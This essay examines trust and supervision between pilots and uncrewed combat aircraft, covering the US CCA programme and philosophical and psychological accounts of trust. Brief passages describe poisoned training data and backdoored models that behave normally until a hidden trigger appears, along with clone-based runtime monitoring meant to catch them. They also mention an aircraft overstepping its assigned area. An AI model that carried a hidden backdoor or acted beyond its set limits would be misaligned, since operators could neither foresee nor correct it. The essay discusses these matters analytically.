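# Trust and supervision between human operators and autonomous machines in military teams

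## Crewed and uncrewed teams, and what trust and supervision mean in them

In crewed-uncrewed teaming, crewed and uncrewed platforms operate as one group, and people in the crewed platform direct the uncrewed ones. The usual abbreviation, MUM-T, comes from the older name "manned-unmanned teaming". The US Army began to experiment with it in the 1990s, using helicopters and drones, and air forces are now buying uncrewed armed jets that will fly beside crewed fighters. The people in such a team depend on machines that operate out of their sight, flying, searching and sometimes shooting. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and officers have all written about how far to trust those machines and how closely to watch them.

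A pilot in a single-seat fighter might direct four armed uncrewed aircraft. Two fly ahead and search for hostile aircraft with their radars, while two stay back with missiles. The pilot gives each one a task and an area, and the software aboard works out the course, speed and height. The pilot must also fly the fighter, answer the radio and avoid the enemy, so about once a minute the pilot has to decide whether to check on the four aircraft or leave them alone. If a proper check takes ten seconds, an illustrative but plausible figure, checking all four takes forty seconds of every minute. If the pilot does not check, one of them may stray out of its area or start to track an airliner without anyone knowing.

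Fighter pilots already have a lot to manage without directing drones. In *The Air Force's next-gen fighter jets may act like Star Wars' C-3PO*, Roza cites a historian's count for the F-16, an older fighter, of about 20 pieces of information on the head-up display and about 16 choices on the control stick. A former F-15 pilot told Roza that directing a group of drones would make the fighter pilot "essentially an air battle manager", a different job that takes years to learn.

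### Levels of interoperability

What a pilot can do with an uncrewed aircraft depends first on the connection between the two, which engineers grade in five levels. *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese review of the field, pairs each of these levels with a level of ability in the uncrewed aircraft. "Payload" here means whatever the aircraft carries for its task, such as a camera, a radar or a missile.

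| Level | What the crewed aircraft can do | What the uncrewed aircraft can do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange data with it through a ground station | Follow fixed control schemes |
| 2 | Receive its data directly | Cope with some uncertainty, diagnose its own faults and reconfigure around them |
| 3 | Control its payload | Replan its task when the situation changes |
| 4 | Control its flight | Coordinate with other aircraft and systems |
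| 5 | Control its launch and recovery | Learn, and organise itself within a swarm |

The access levels are the same as those in NATO's standard 4586, which Zhang and colleagues cite. The pilot in the example works at level 4. The pilot receives radar pictures from the two forward aircraft, can switch on a radar or release a missile, and can redirect any of the four aircraft. A ground crew handles take-off and landing.

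The two right-hand columns of the table need not rise together, although the table suggests they do. The owner of a radio-controlled model aeroplane has full control of its flight, but the aeroplane does nothing unaided. A homing missile does a good deal by itself and may take no orders after launch. Access determines what the pilot may command, while the machine's own ability determines how much work is left for the pilot after each command, so level 4 can be two quite different jobs. At one extreme, the pilot would have to steer four aircraft by hand while flying a fifth, which no one could do.

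American tests show an attempt to move away from that extreme. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 drone from a tablet in the cockpit (SlashGear, *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*). In a later test with the same two types, the pilot gave intermediate-level orders, such as to perform a manoeuvre, move a waypoint, fly a patrol or carry out a simulated engagement (The Aviationist, *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test*, 2026). By October 2026 an F-22 pilot was giving the newer FQ-44 what Stassis calls high-level directives, which the aircraft's software interpreted and executed in real time (*US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, 2026).

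### The programmes in 2026

That newer aircraft belongs to the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which has the fullest public record of any such programme. *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Military Times, 2026) describes jet-powered aircraft that fly with fighters such as the F-35, extend the fighters' sensors and weapons, and take on risks that pilots would otherwise face. The June 2026 contracts moved two types into production, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A, whose prototypes are called the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. At that point the Air Force expected to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026).

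The two prototypes first flew in August and October 2025. One of the General Atomics aircraft crashed early in 2026, and tests of that type paused and later resumed (45eNord.ca, *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44*, 2026). In July 2026 the Anduril aircraft fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a target that existed only as data. The General Atomics aircraft did the same in November from an internal weapons bay (Stassis, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 2026). Both types were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

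Firing a missile at a digital target is good evidence that the weapon leaves the aircraft properly and that the order to fire gets through, but very weak evidence of whether a busy pilot can keep track of the aircraft that fired. The October flight is more relevant to that question, but it paired one F-22 with only one uncrewed aircraft. *Wystarczyło wydać rozkaz. Pilot myśliwca zrobił coś wyjątkowego z wojskowym dronem* (2026), in the Polish magazine CHIP, points out that the Air Force did not disclose the delay in the link, how often the pilot had to intervene, or how the pilot's workload grows with each added aircraft, all of which one would want to know before judging whether a pilot can supervise four.

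Four is on the high side of present plans. A Russian news item, VPK.name's *ВВС США заключили производственные контракты по программе БАК CCA*, gives a planning ratio of two CCA for each crewed F-47 or F-35A, and Shephard Media's *Scaling for diverse fleet needs* treats the ratio as something buyers have yet to decide. But Roza wrote of half a dozen or more. Larger numbers are attractive because they give each pilot more missiles. By CHIP's figures, an F-22 carries six AIM-120s in its internal bays, and Anduril's aircraft should eventually carry up to four. With four such wingmen, the F-22 pilot would command 22 missiles, 16 of them on uncrewed aircraft.

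In the American programme, the Air Force buys the aircraft and the software that flies them under separate contracts, an arrangement it calls "software sold separately" in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Six companies may compete to supply the software, three have started work, and the service plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A common architecture lets any vendor's software run on either aircraft and lets engineers update it quickly. This is sensible procurement, but it affects trust in a way that the programme's press releases don't discuss. A pilot who has spent a year learning how an aircraft behaves has mostly learned how its software behaves, and an update can make part of that experience out of date without changing how the aircraft looks.

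Europe is at an earlier stage. According to Air Combat Command's *collaborative combat aircraft* page, the US Department of the Air Force and the Dutch defence ministry formalised a partnership in April 2026 to acquire prototype CCA. General Atomics also plans to build variants of its aircraft in Germany. European designs named by Shephard Media include a stealthy combat drone from Dassault, announced in 2025 as the successor to the experimental nEUROn, and the CA-1 Europa from the German company Helsing. Australia has the MQ-28A, which Zhang and colleagues list as a joint project with the United States dating from 2019. Its design lets crews swap payloads quickly, for instance between sensing and electronic warfare.

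The open record on China is thinner. Zhang and colleagues tabulate American, British and Australian projects but no Chinese ones. They do cite reports from 2020 and 2022 in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), on drones that guided strikes. In the 2022 report, helicopters carried out the strikes. They also cite a January 2023 report by the state news agency Xinhua on a joint helicopter and drone drill. Guiding a strike requires only the lower levels of the ladder, where one aircraft uses another's sensor data. Drills this old are a poor guide to what the PLA can do in 2026.

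### Automation, autonomy and the loop

An automated system carries out a scripted task by following rules set beforehand, as an autopilot does when it holds an altitude. An autonomous system receives a goal and chooses its own actions to reach it, in circumstances that nobody listed in advance. When the pilot tells one of the forward aircraft to search an area, for example, the aircraft chooses its own turns. The difference is one of degree, and the Air Force calls its aircraft "semi-autonomous".

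The difference changes what the pilot has to trust. A pilot can know what an autopilot will do, but knows only what the searching aircraft is supposed to achieve and has to form some expectation about the rest. Machine learning makes this harder, since a learned system's behaviour comes from training data and not from rules that an engineer could show the pilot. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, observes that most research on trust concerns older, scripted automation. It suggests that more sophisticated systems may worsen people's existing tendency to overtrust very complex ones, or may lose their team's trust by adapting and behaving in surprising ways.

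A second set of terms describes the person's role. A person is *in the loop* when they must approve each action, *on the loop* when they can intervene while the machine acts, and *out of the loop* when they have no part once the machine is launched. These labels fit single functions much better than whole aircraft. Our pilot is in the loop for firing a missile and on the loop for the search pattern. If jamming cuts the link to one aircraft, the pilot is out of the loop for everything that aircraft does until the link returns. CHIP expects that an aircraft in that state would still fly safely and carry out some of its earlier instructions, but without new target data or orders.

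Official promises about control need reading with this in mind. The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator alone decides on release and keeps command of the aircraft "at all times". In the same announcement a general says the July test showed that the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible. The pilot sets the limits and approves the shot, and the machine does the steps in between. But that puts a lot of weight on the moment of approval. If the pilot approves a shot and the picture changes before the missile leaves, human control consists in the pilot noticing in time, and "at all times" is a hard promise to keep over a radio link that an enemy will try to break. (The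 US rules on human judgement in the use of such weapons are in Defense Department Directive 3000.09.)

### Trust, reliance and supervision

Much later work starts from the definition of trust in John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*. The review defines trust as an operator's attitude that a machine will help achieve the operator's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the operator is exposed to loss. A pilot trusts an uncrewed aircraft flying ahead when the pilot expects it to find an approaching enemy, cannot be sure that it will, and may die if it does not. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a CSET study of American military research, defines trust more narrowly as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do defined tasks. This definition is easier to apply to software used at a desk, but it leaves out the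 exposure to loss, which a pilot would probably mention first.

Reliance means leaving a task to the machine or acting on its output. Trust is only one cause of reliance. A pilot with a missile inbound will leave the search to the forward aircraft even without trusting them, because there is no time for anything else. Another pilot may trust the same aircraft and still search with the fighter's own radar, because the squadron's orders require it. Konaev and colleagues note that some researchers ask people how much they trust a machine, some record brain activity or facial expressions, and some count how often people take the machine's advice. That count measures reliance, and it measures trust only to the extent that nothing else pushed people to accept the advice.

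Supervision is watching a machine while it acts, with the knowledge, time and authority to change or stop what it does. Suppose the pilot sees one of the armed aircraft turn towards an airliner. To supervise that aircraft, the pilot must be able to recognise the airliner, have enough time left to act, and have the authority to call the armed aircraft off. Verification is testing and checking a machine before anyone uses it. The flights over the Mojave are verification, and however thorough they are, they end before the mission starts.

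*Calibrated trust* matches what the machine can do in the current situation. A calibrated pilot lets the four aircraft keep their own spacing in clear air, which they do well, but checks their target identifications closely once the enemy begins to jam. *Overtrust* is more trust than the machine's performance warrants, as when the pilot keeps accepting those identifications under jamming because they were right all morning. *Undertrust* is less trust than the performance warrants, as when the pilot checks every change of heading by an aircraft that has never made a bad one, and misses a warning about the fighter itself. Konaev and colleagues write that too little trust leads to disuse and lost time, and too much leads to overreliance. CSET lists accidents, friendly fire and harm to civilians among the military risks.

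Trust depends heavily on the situation in which a machine is used. Konaev and colleagues quote a 2017 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, that trust "is not an innate trait of the system". An engineer can make an aircraft more reliable or its behaviour easier to read, but neither guarantees that a particular pilot will expect the right things of it on a particular day. Even so, defense research had put most of its effort into the machine. CSET searched the descriptions of US military science and technology programmes and found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 research components on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI. A word count is a crude measure, since a project on explaining a machine's outputs may bear on trust without naming it, but the numbers are very small.

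### The question

A machine that needs constant watching saves little labour. If the pilot has to follow every turn of the four aircraft, the air force has moved the work of four pilots into one cockpit. But without supervision, a machine may do harm that nobody is there to stop. The worst harm would be a missile fired at the wrong target, which is intolerable however cheap the aircraft. Losing an aircraft is less serious, since the Air Force calls these aircraft "attritable", meaning cheap enough to risk in combat.

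"Trust but supervise" means that the operator should delegate to the machine and keep watching it. An air force could instead concentrate on verifying the uncrewed aircraft and then leave them unsupervised in flight, or it could delegate only tasks in which a mistake would do little harm, such as carrying a radar, and keep the missiles on the crewed fighter. The approach is attractive because it seems to save labour and keep the safeguard, but whether it does both is open to dispute from several sides. Some philosophers hold that checking on someone already means withholding trust. Chinese military writers, who discuss the loop in their own terms, approach the matter from the perspective of command. The pilot's difficulty is more immediate, because the phrase does not specify how often to look, at which of the four aircraft, or what to neglect in the meantime.

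## Whether trusting a machine is compatible with watching it

Some philosophers would call "trust but supervise" a contradiction, and Taddeo gives the most direct argument for this view in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*. In her opening example, Alice tells Bob that the grocery shop down the road has closed for the day. Because Bob trusts her, he does not walk there to check or ask how she knows. He starts thinking about where else to shop.

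Taddeo defines trust as a property of a relation between two agents, which makes the relation advantageous to one of them. That agent (the trustor) has a goal, and the other (the trustee) can perform a task that would help to reach it. The relation between them, such as communication or delegation, serves that goal. It gains the property of trust when the trustor considers the trustee trustworthy and chooses to reach the goal through the trustee's task. The trustor then saves effort, because it need not do the task or supervise the trustee. Taddeo summarises, "Delegation without supervision characterises the presence of trust."

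The pilot with four uncrewed aircraft fits this. The pilot wants to find enemy fighters before they can shoot, and chooses to do so by having the two forward aircraft search with radar. A pilot who considers them good at searching, gives them an area and then waits for a report trusts them fully. If the pilot instead opens every aircraft's radar picture once a minute, the pilot still avoids the work of steering but takes back most of the work of overseeing.

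The definition, though, requires the trustor to choose the trustee and consider the trustee trustworthy, but mentions supervision only in the accompanying explanation. A pilot who thinks the aircraft trustworthy but watches it anyway, because the squadron's orders require it, satisfies the definition's wording. Whether trust is compatible with watching therefore depends on whether the absence of supervision is part of trust or merely its usual effect. Taddeo seems to treat it as part of trust.

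She wants people to keep watching machines. She worries about a habit she calls "trust and forget", in which people hand important tasks to software and remember it only when something goes badly wrong. She wants norms for national defence that require meaningful human oversight. In her terms, then, armed forces should delegate tasks to machines without fully trusting them.

In *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword*, a later paper about software that defends computer networks, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi use "trust" only for delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done. If the person delegating keeps some control, especially the power to end the task, they call it reliance. This is narrower than the usual sense of reliance, which covers anything we leave a task to. On these definitions, a pilot who watches the four aircraft and can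 call any of them back relies on them without trusting them.

Taddeo and colleagues prefer reliance because they think that tests before use can't establish enough to justify trust. Judging a trustee trustworthy requires estimating, from its past behaviour, how likely it is to behave as expected, and how much one stands to lose if it doesn't. An attacker can make past behaviour misleading. In one experiment they cite, adding 8% erroneous data to a system that sets drug doses changed the doses of half the patients by about 75%. In another, researchers added images of stop signs with a special sticker to a training set and labelled them as speed limits, after which the model misread any stop sign that carried the sticker. A model with a hidden trigger of this kind, called a backdoor, behaves normally until the trigger appears. Engineers also can't test every possible disturbance of the inputs,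 because there are far too many.

The proposed remedy is constant monitoring during use. The supplier keeps a clone of the system in controlled conditions, exposes it to simulated attacks, and raises an alarm when the deployed system diverges from the clone by more than a set amount. The argument for monitoring applies well to armed aircraft, since an enemy has every reason to tamper with them, but the method suits them less well. An aircraft over enemy territory meets situations the clone was never tested in, and it can report its behaviour only while its radio link works. Still, the proposal shows that the monitor need not always be a person. If software did the comparing, the pilot would have to trust its alarms, but would check the aircraft only when one sounded.

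### Betrayal and disappointment

An older argument leads to the stronger conclusion that nobody can trust a machine at all, watched or unwatched. It comes from *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 article by Baier to which much of the later philosophy responds. Baier argues that trusting people differs from merely relying on them because a person who trusts depends on the other's good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had counted on his habits and not on any concern for them. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

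If trust is the kind of reliance that can be betrayed, machines are poor candidates for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out that a broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but can't betray anyone. Similarly, if a forward aircraft misses an enemy fighter, the pilot may die, but the aircraft never had any good will toward the pilot. An engineer who certified the radar despite knowing of a fault is capable of good will, so the pilot could rightly feel betrayed by that engineer. Some philosophers conclude that AI systems can only be relied on, not trusted. They add that calling such systems trustworthy invites people to treat them as human and draws attention away from the people who build and use them.

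However, good will may be the wrong test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections: we seem to trust strangers without presuming they wish us well, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Baier's contrast was also milder than its reputation. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a paper on her influence, notes that she wrote "betrayed, or at least let down" and that most later writers ignored the second phrase. People use the word "trust" even more loosely in ordinary speech. Viehoff (2023) observes that they talk of trusting a map application, a phone battery or a robot vacuum cleaner, and that most subjects in experiments readily rate the trustworthiness of AI agents. *Keep Trusting*, a reply to the reliance-only view, treats trust between people and trust in AI as distinct notions with a common core.

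Whether to call it trust or reliance matters less to the pilot than the literature might suggest. Either way, the pilot stakes a life on the aircraft and has to decide how often to check it. If machines can only be relied on, the contradiction between trusting and watching disappears. Watching a friend too closely can damage the friendship, but watching a machine would be like setting a second alarm clock, which takes away no trust because there was none to begin with. "Trust but supervise" would then be badly worded advice, but people could follow it.

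Baier's treatment of trust as a relation with three places is more useful here. A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion in looking after it. B can fail by doing too much. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well, because people normally pick up cues about the limits of what they have been entrusted with. An uncrewed aircraft that leaves its assigned area to get a better radar picture also oversteps, but it has not picked up such cues, so somebody has to write the limits down beforehand or notice when the aircraft crosses them.

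### Predictability and values

*Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) begins with what soldiers need from one another in combat. It distinguishes two kinds of trust, which the slides for a related talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, label thin and thick. Thin trust is confidence about what something will do. It comes from a record of predictable, reliable behaviour and applies only to the known situations that produced the record. Thick trust is confidence about why someone will act, based on knowing their values, beliefs and dispositions. It extends to new situations, because a soldier who knows a comrade's priorities can guess what the comrade will do somewhere neither has been before.

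On this account, soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment. A truck's behavior has purely mechanical causes, so a soldier can expect only that it will start every morning. Soldiers need thick trust in each other because conditions in battle change quickly and training can't cover every situation.

An autonomous weapon fits neither case. Roff and Danks mean a machine that identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator's intervention, recognises changes in its context and makes plans that go beyond its immediate goal. Such a machine undermines thin trust because it can do something new even in a familiar situation. It also undermines thick trust because it lacks human beliefs and desires, so soldiers can't work out its reasons as they would a comrade's, particularly if it learns. The slides call it a paradox that, at least for near-future weapons, more autonomy means less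 trust. The article concludes that existing ways of buying, training with and deploying weapons give soldiers no way to come to trust an autonomous one.

One step in this argument looks weak. Infantry call for artillery fire from crews they have never met and whose values they don't know in any detail. They trust the crews' training and the institution behind it. Roff and Danks could answer that soldiers in one army assume they share a set of values, but don't assume that software shares them. That is fair, but it means thick trust can rest on something more general than acquaintance, and an institution might supply part of it for machines.

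Thick trust may also require less of a mind in the machine than the word "beliefs" suggests. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks said that one can hardly know whether a system will do the right thing in a new situation without understanding what it prioritises and what actions are open to it. A pilot could learn some of that. If a forward aircraft's software ranks staying undetected above keeping a target in view, a pilot who knows the ranking can expect the aircraft to switch off its radar when an enemy comes close, even if this never came up in an exercise. Engineers can state such a ranking for software that plans from explicit goals. For a learned system they may have to infer it from behaviour, so the pilot would again be relying on the system's record, with its limits.

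The aircraft now entering production don't quite match the weapon that Roff and Danks describe, since a person must approve each shot. Their argument therefore applies to only some of the aircraft's tasks. Thin trust is enough for releasing a missile, because engineers can test that scripted sequence many times. The pilot needs something closer to thick trust for the search and for whatever an aircraft does after jamming cuts its link.

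The slides suggest three remedies and say that an army may need all of them. A specialised soldier could act as the machine's handler, as some soldiers do for military animals. The machine could train with the whole unit, from boot camp onward or on low-stakes missions. The armed forces could also change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses. Frequent updates to the flying software would make all three harder.

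### Trust in degrees

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from speaking of trust as all or nothing. "A trusts B" is usually short for "A trusts B to do X", a formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the political theorist Russell Hardin. A calibrated pilot can check how the aircraft identify targets without trusting them any less to keep their spacing. Checking only the two forward aircraft, every second minute, takes an average of ten seconds a minute, instead of the forty needed to check all four every minute.

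Dividing trust by task, however, doesn't settle whether the pilot can both trust the machine's identifications and check them. The same encyclopedia entry suggests that monitoring lowers trust "after a certain threshold perhaps", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* leaves open whether such a threshold exists. Even Taddeo and colleagues accept that trust is compatible with "a very minimal level of" control. On most accounts, then, the pilot can check occasionally and still trust the machine, but nobody has specified how much checking is compatible with trust.

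People check for reasons other than doubt. Airline pilots routinely cross-check each other's settings, and neither takes offence. Let *p* be the chance that an identification is wrong, *q* the chance that a look would catch the error in time, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the loss from the time and attention a look takes. A look is worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose, using invented figures, that one identification in a thousand is wrong, that a look catches half of the errors, and that an error kills 300 people in an airliner. Each ten-second look then saves 0.15 lives on average, even though the pilot is 99.9% sure of the aircraft. A pilot can therefore place a high degree of trust in the aircraft and still have a strong reason to check it when the stakes are high enough. Checking is pointless, however, if the pilot sees only what the aircraft's own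 radar has already misread, because *q* is then close to zero.

Taddeo and colleagues would describe this pilot differently. They include the size of the possible loss when judging trustworthiness, so a large enough loss makes trust unjustified however small the chance of error. But they would give the same advice, to delegate the task and keep control of it, so the disagreement here is mostly about words.

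There is also some evidence that oversight supports soldiers' trust. In the commentary *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) writes that American service members' trust in partnering with AI depends on the machines' technical specifications, their perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Regulatory oversight is very different from a pilot watching a screen, and Lushenko also finds that service members are sceptical of the merits of human-machine teaming overall. Still, the role of oversight in their trust is evidence against a simple rule that more checking means less trust.

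### Subordinates and dogs

Officers have long delegated to people they also check. The usual model is mission command, which has its roots in a Prussian school of warfare. C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, describes it as giving a commander an objective and trusting that commander to meet it without consulting superiors first. Ben Jensen, a professor at the US Marine Corps University, told a symposium that "mission command really is a management of trust" and asked whether it could be reconciled with algorithms that take over part of people's choices.

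The analogy supports "trust but supervise" less than it first appears to. In mission command, a superior trains and briefs a subordinate beforehand and hears a report afterwards, but mostly stays out of the way in between. A superior who asked for news every minute would no longer be practising mission command. The practice therefore combines trust with verification and audit, and deliberately limits supervision, much as Taddeo would predict.

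When communications fail, an uncrewed aircraft is in a similar position to a pilot. In the same report, Air Force general David Kumashiro said that people at the front must understand their authority in advance so that they can carry on once the enemy has cut them off. Before take-off, an uncrewed aircraft likewise needs to have on board the limits within which it may act alone.

Mission command suits software poorly when an order no longer serves its purpose. A human wingman told to search an area knows what the search is for. If enemy fighters pass just outside the area, the wingman will follow them or at least call. Software that received only the boundaries may keep to them and report nothing. The wingman can also ask what an order means, refuse an unlawful one and face a court martial. Much of the trust in mission command depends on those abilities, and an officer who gives software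 the same latitude is relying on abilities it lacks. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks that future commanders understand their artificial teammates well enough to challenge them as well as work with them. Mission command alone would not teach this supervisory skill.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, builds an account on the idea of the handler. Other writers have compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, or described soldier and machine as a centaur, half man and half horse. Wood finds children too unpredictable for the comparison, and objects that the centaur image hides how far the machine acts independently of the person. A combat assault dog seems closer because it is highly trained and usually reliable, but nobody can see into its reasoning and it may still do something its handler did not want.

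Wood argues that handlers manage this through familiarity. They get a feel for the conditions in which a dog is likely to misbehave, even when they can't say what tipped them off. He thinks transparency matters less, since people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. He uses the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's division of trust into four facets: whether someone is reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. If an opaque machine works in test after test and holds back whenever a target is unclear, people can fairly call it capable, reliable and, with some awkwardness, ethical. But it is unclear how a machine could be sincere.

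Wood's proposal demands a lot of handlers. They take part when engineers train the system, so that they can see its errors and the data behind them, and they try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler decides whether to deploy the machine, halts any strike that would be unlawful, and is responsible for what the machine does. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find faults and has some say over retraining. On this account, trust and supervision support each other, because a handler who is familiar with a machine knows when to watch it.

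Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. A dog errs alone, out of fear or frenzy, whereas networked machines can spread a single fault across a fleet. Machines also err for different reasons, such as bad data or electronic attack, so a handler must learn different signs. Attachment is another danger. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, even though robots are sent to keep soldiers out of danger. He suggests pairing people with a program that can be loaded into whichever vehicle is going out, so that they don't lose their partner when they lose the vehicle. Buying aircraft and software separately suits this approach.

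The backdoor cases that Taddeo and colleagues describe are a more serious difficulty. A nervous dog usually shows that it is nervous, but a model with a hidden trigger behaves perfectly until the trigger appears, so a handler with a thousand hours of experience gets no more warning than a beginner. Familiarity also takes time and contact, and a pilot has little of either when directing four aircraft beyond visual range and getting new software with each update. Wood warns that nobody can simply buy a trained dog and expect it to obey, but large air forces buy their software from vendors, and it is hard to imagine every future pilot attending its training. A few pilots might attend and teach the rest, whose trust would then be second-hand.

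### Testing, watching and auditing

These disputes are easier to follow if the checks are sorted by timing into verification before use, supervision during use, and audit afterwards, when someone examines records of what the machine did. Most of the writers discussed here do not sort checks this way, so several of the entries below are inferences from what they wrote.

| Account of trust | Verification | Supervision | Audit |
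|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and See: an attitude | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Taddeo: delegation without supervision | Compatible | Excluded, or kept to a minimum | Compatible, if the trustor acts without waiting for it |
| Baier: reliance on good will | Compatible | Excluded once it leaves the trusted person no discretion | Compatible |
| Roff and Danks: thin trust | Needed | Compatible | Compatible |
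| Roff and Danks: thick trust | Not enough | Compatible | Compatible |
| Wood: the handler's familiarity | Needed, with the handler present | Part of the handler's work | Part of the handler's work |

Only supervision conflicts with any of these accounts of trust. For example, Bob could trust Alice today and still ask around next month about how often she is right.

An audit can find errors that supervision misses. Taddeo cites COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. The news organisation ProPublica reviewed past scores and found that, among people who did not reoffend within two years, the software had misclassified 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. A judge looking at one score at a time could not have seen this disparity, however closely they looked. Similarly, a review of hundreds of sorties might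 show that the identification software confuses two types of aircraft in a certain light, although the review would come too late for anyone already misidentified.

"Trust, but verify" is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to quote in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over nuclear missiles. Inspectors could verify an agreement by counting missiles and confirming their destruction. To engineers, verifying means testing before use. In both cases, the verifier establishes a fact but does not control the weapon or machine. An inspector who found a hidden missile could report it but could not stop its launch. Supervising a machine also requires paying attention throughout the mission and having the power to step in.

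Besides taking up the pilot's time, that power gives an adversary a target. Danks told Increment that if a weapon has an off button, the adversary will try very hard to press it. He would instead have a person decide earlier whether to launch, after looking properly at the system and its surroundings and knowing that recall may be impossible. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, poses a similar choice in its subtitle, "Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?" The objection about the off button has less force for the uncrewed wingmen, because they need a radio link for their orders anyway, and an enemy who could send commands over it could do more harm than switching them off.

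Jamming is the harder problem because it stops the pilot from watching the aircraft, leaving only the tests, the training and the record of earlier flights as grounds for trusting it. A pilot who would send an aircraft forward only if able to watch it can't count on being able to, so the decision to launch has to allow for the aircraft going unwatched.

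## How an operator's trust forms, falls and recovers

Pilots have opinions about an uncrewed aircraft before they have seen it do anything, and their trust starts from those opinions. Much of their trust then comes from flying with the aircraft.

### Before the first flight

In a 2015 review, Hoff and Bashir divided trust in automation into three layers, summarised in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026). Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines in general. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload and danger, and learned trust comes from experience with the machine itself.

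Psychologists use questionnaires to measure a person's disposition to trust automation. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper describe using one in which fighter pilots rate how far they agree that "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." A pilot who agrees strongly will have little patience even with an aircraft that is right 95% of the time.

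Pilots may be more willing than other people to trust machines. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) compared 14 military pilots with 14 people who had little or no flying experience. The pilots scored 3.96 out of 5 on a test of propensity to trust technology, and the others scored 3.58. However, the pilots were 17 years older on average, and older people in the sample tended to score higher, so flying experience may not explain the difference.

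Disposition seems to matter much less than what the machine does. Kalluri reports correlations from a 2021 meta-analysis of trust in robots, led by Hancock: 0.60 between trust and the robot's performance, 0.45 for its other attributes, such as transparency, and 0.22 for the personal characteristics of the human. Squaring these numbers gives the share of the variation in trust that goes with each factor, which is 36% for performance and only 5% for personal characteristics. (Kalluri gives the size of the meta-analysis as 69 studies in one passage and 142 in another, so I would not lean on the second decimal place.)

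A new pilot also hears about the aircraft from other people. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026), a paper on search-and-rescue robots, uses the term "swift trust" for the provisional trust that people extend to a machine they have never worked with. This trust draws on stereotypes, certificates, and past dealings with the machine's supplier. Naval aviation already depends on such second-hand trust. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute explains that a pilot trusts an unfamiliar jet partly because the plane captain has signed off its checks, and trusts an unfamiliar wingman because of the training that the wingman's badge represents. The article proposes that robotics specialists sign off uncrewed aircraft in the same way.

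*TIP* (2023) models reputation mathematically. An operator learns how much a teammate trusts a robot, on a scale from 0 to 1, compares that with their own earlier trust, and updates their own. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully, which is a strong assumption in a squadron, where pilots may exaggerate an aircraft's faults to make a story more entertaining, or keep quiet about them if the commander likes the programme.

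According to Lee and See's 2004 review, operators judge a machine's performance (what it does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it), whatever the source of their information. Suppose one of the forward aircraft fails to detect an enemy fighter. A pilot who considers only performance counts one failure, but one who knows that the radar has a blind spot while the aircraft turns will trust it less during turns and about as much as before at other times. If the designers built the aircraft mainly to jam enemy radars, the failure is little reason to doubt its jamming.

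### A model of trust from experience

Mathematical models of learned trust usually work from performance alone, since successes and failures are easy to count. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a simple one. It keeps two running totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones, and predicts the operator's trust on a scale from 0 to 1:

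trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the operator's attitude before the first task. Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed weight to *b*. The model treats trust as a random quantity that follows a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on *a* and *b*. The formula gives the mean of this distribution, which narrows as the operator gains experience.

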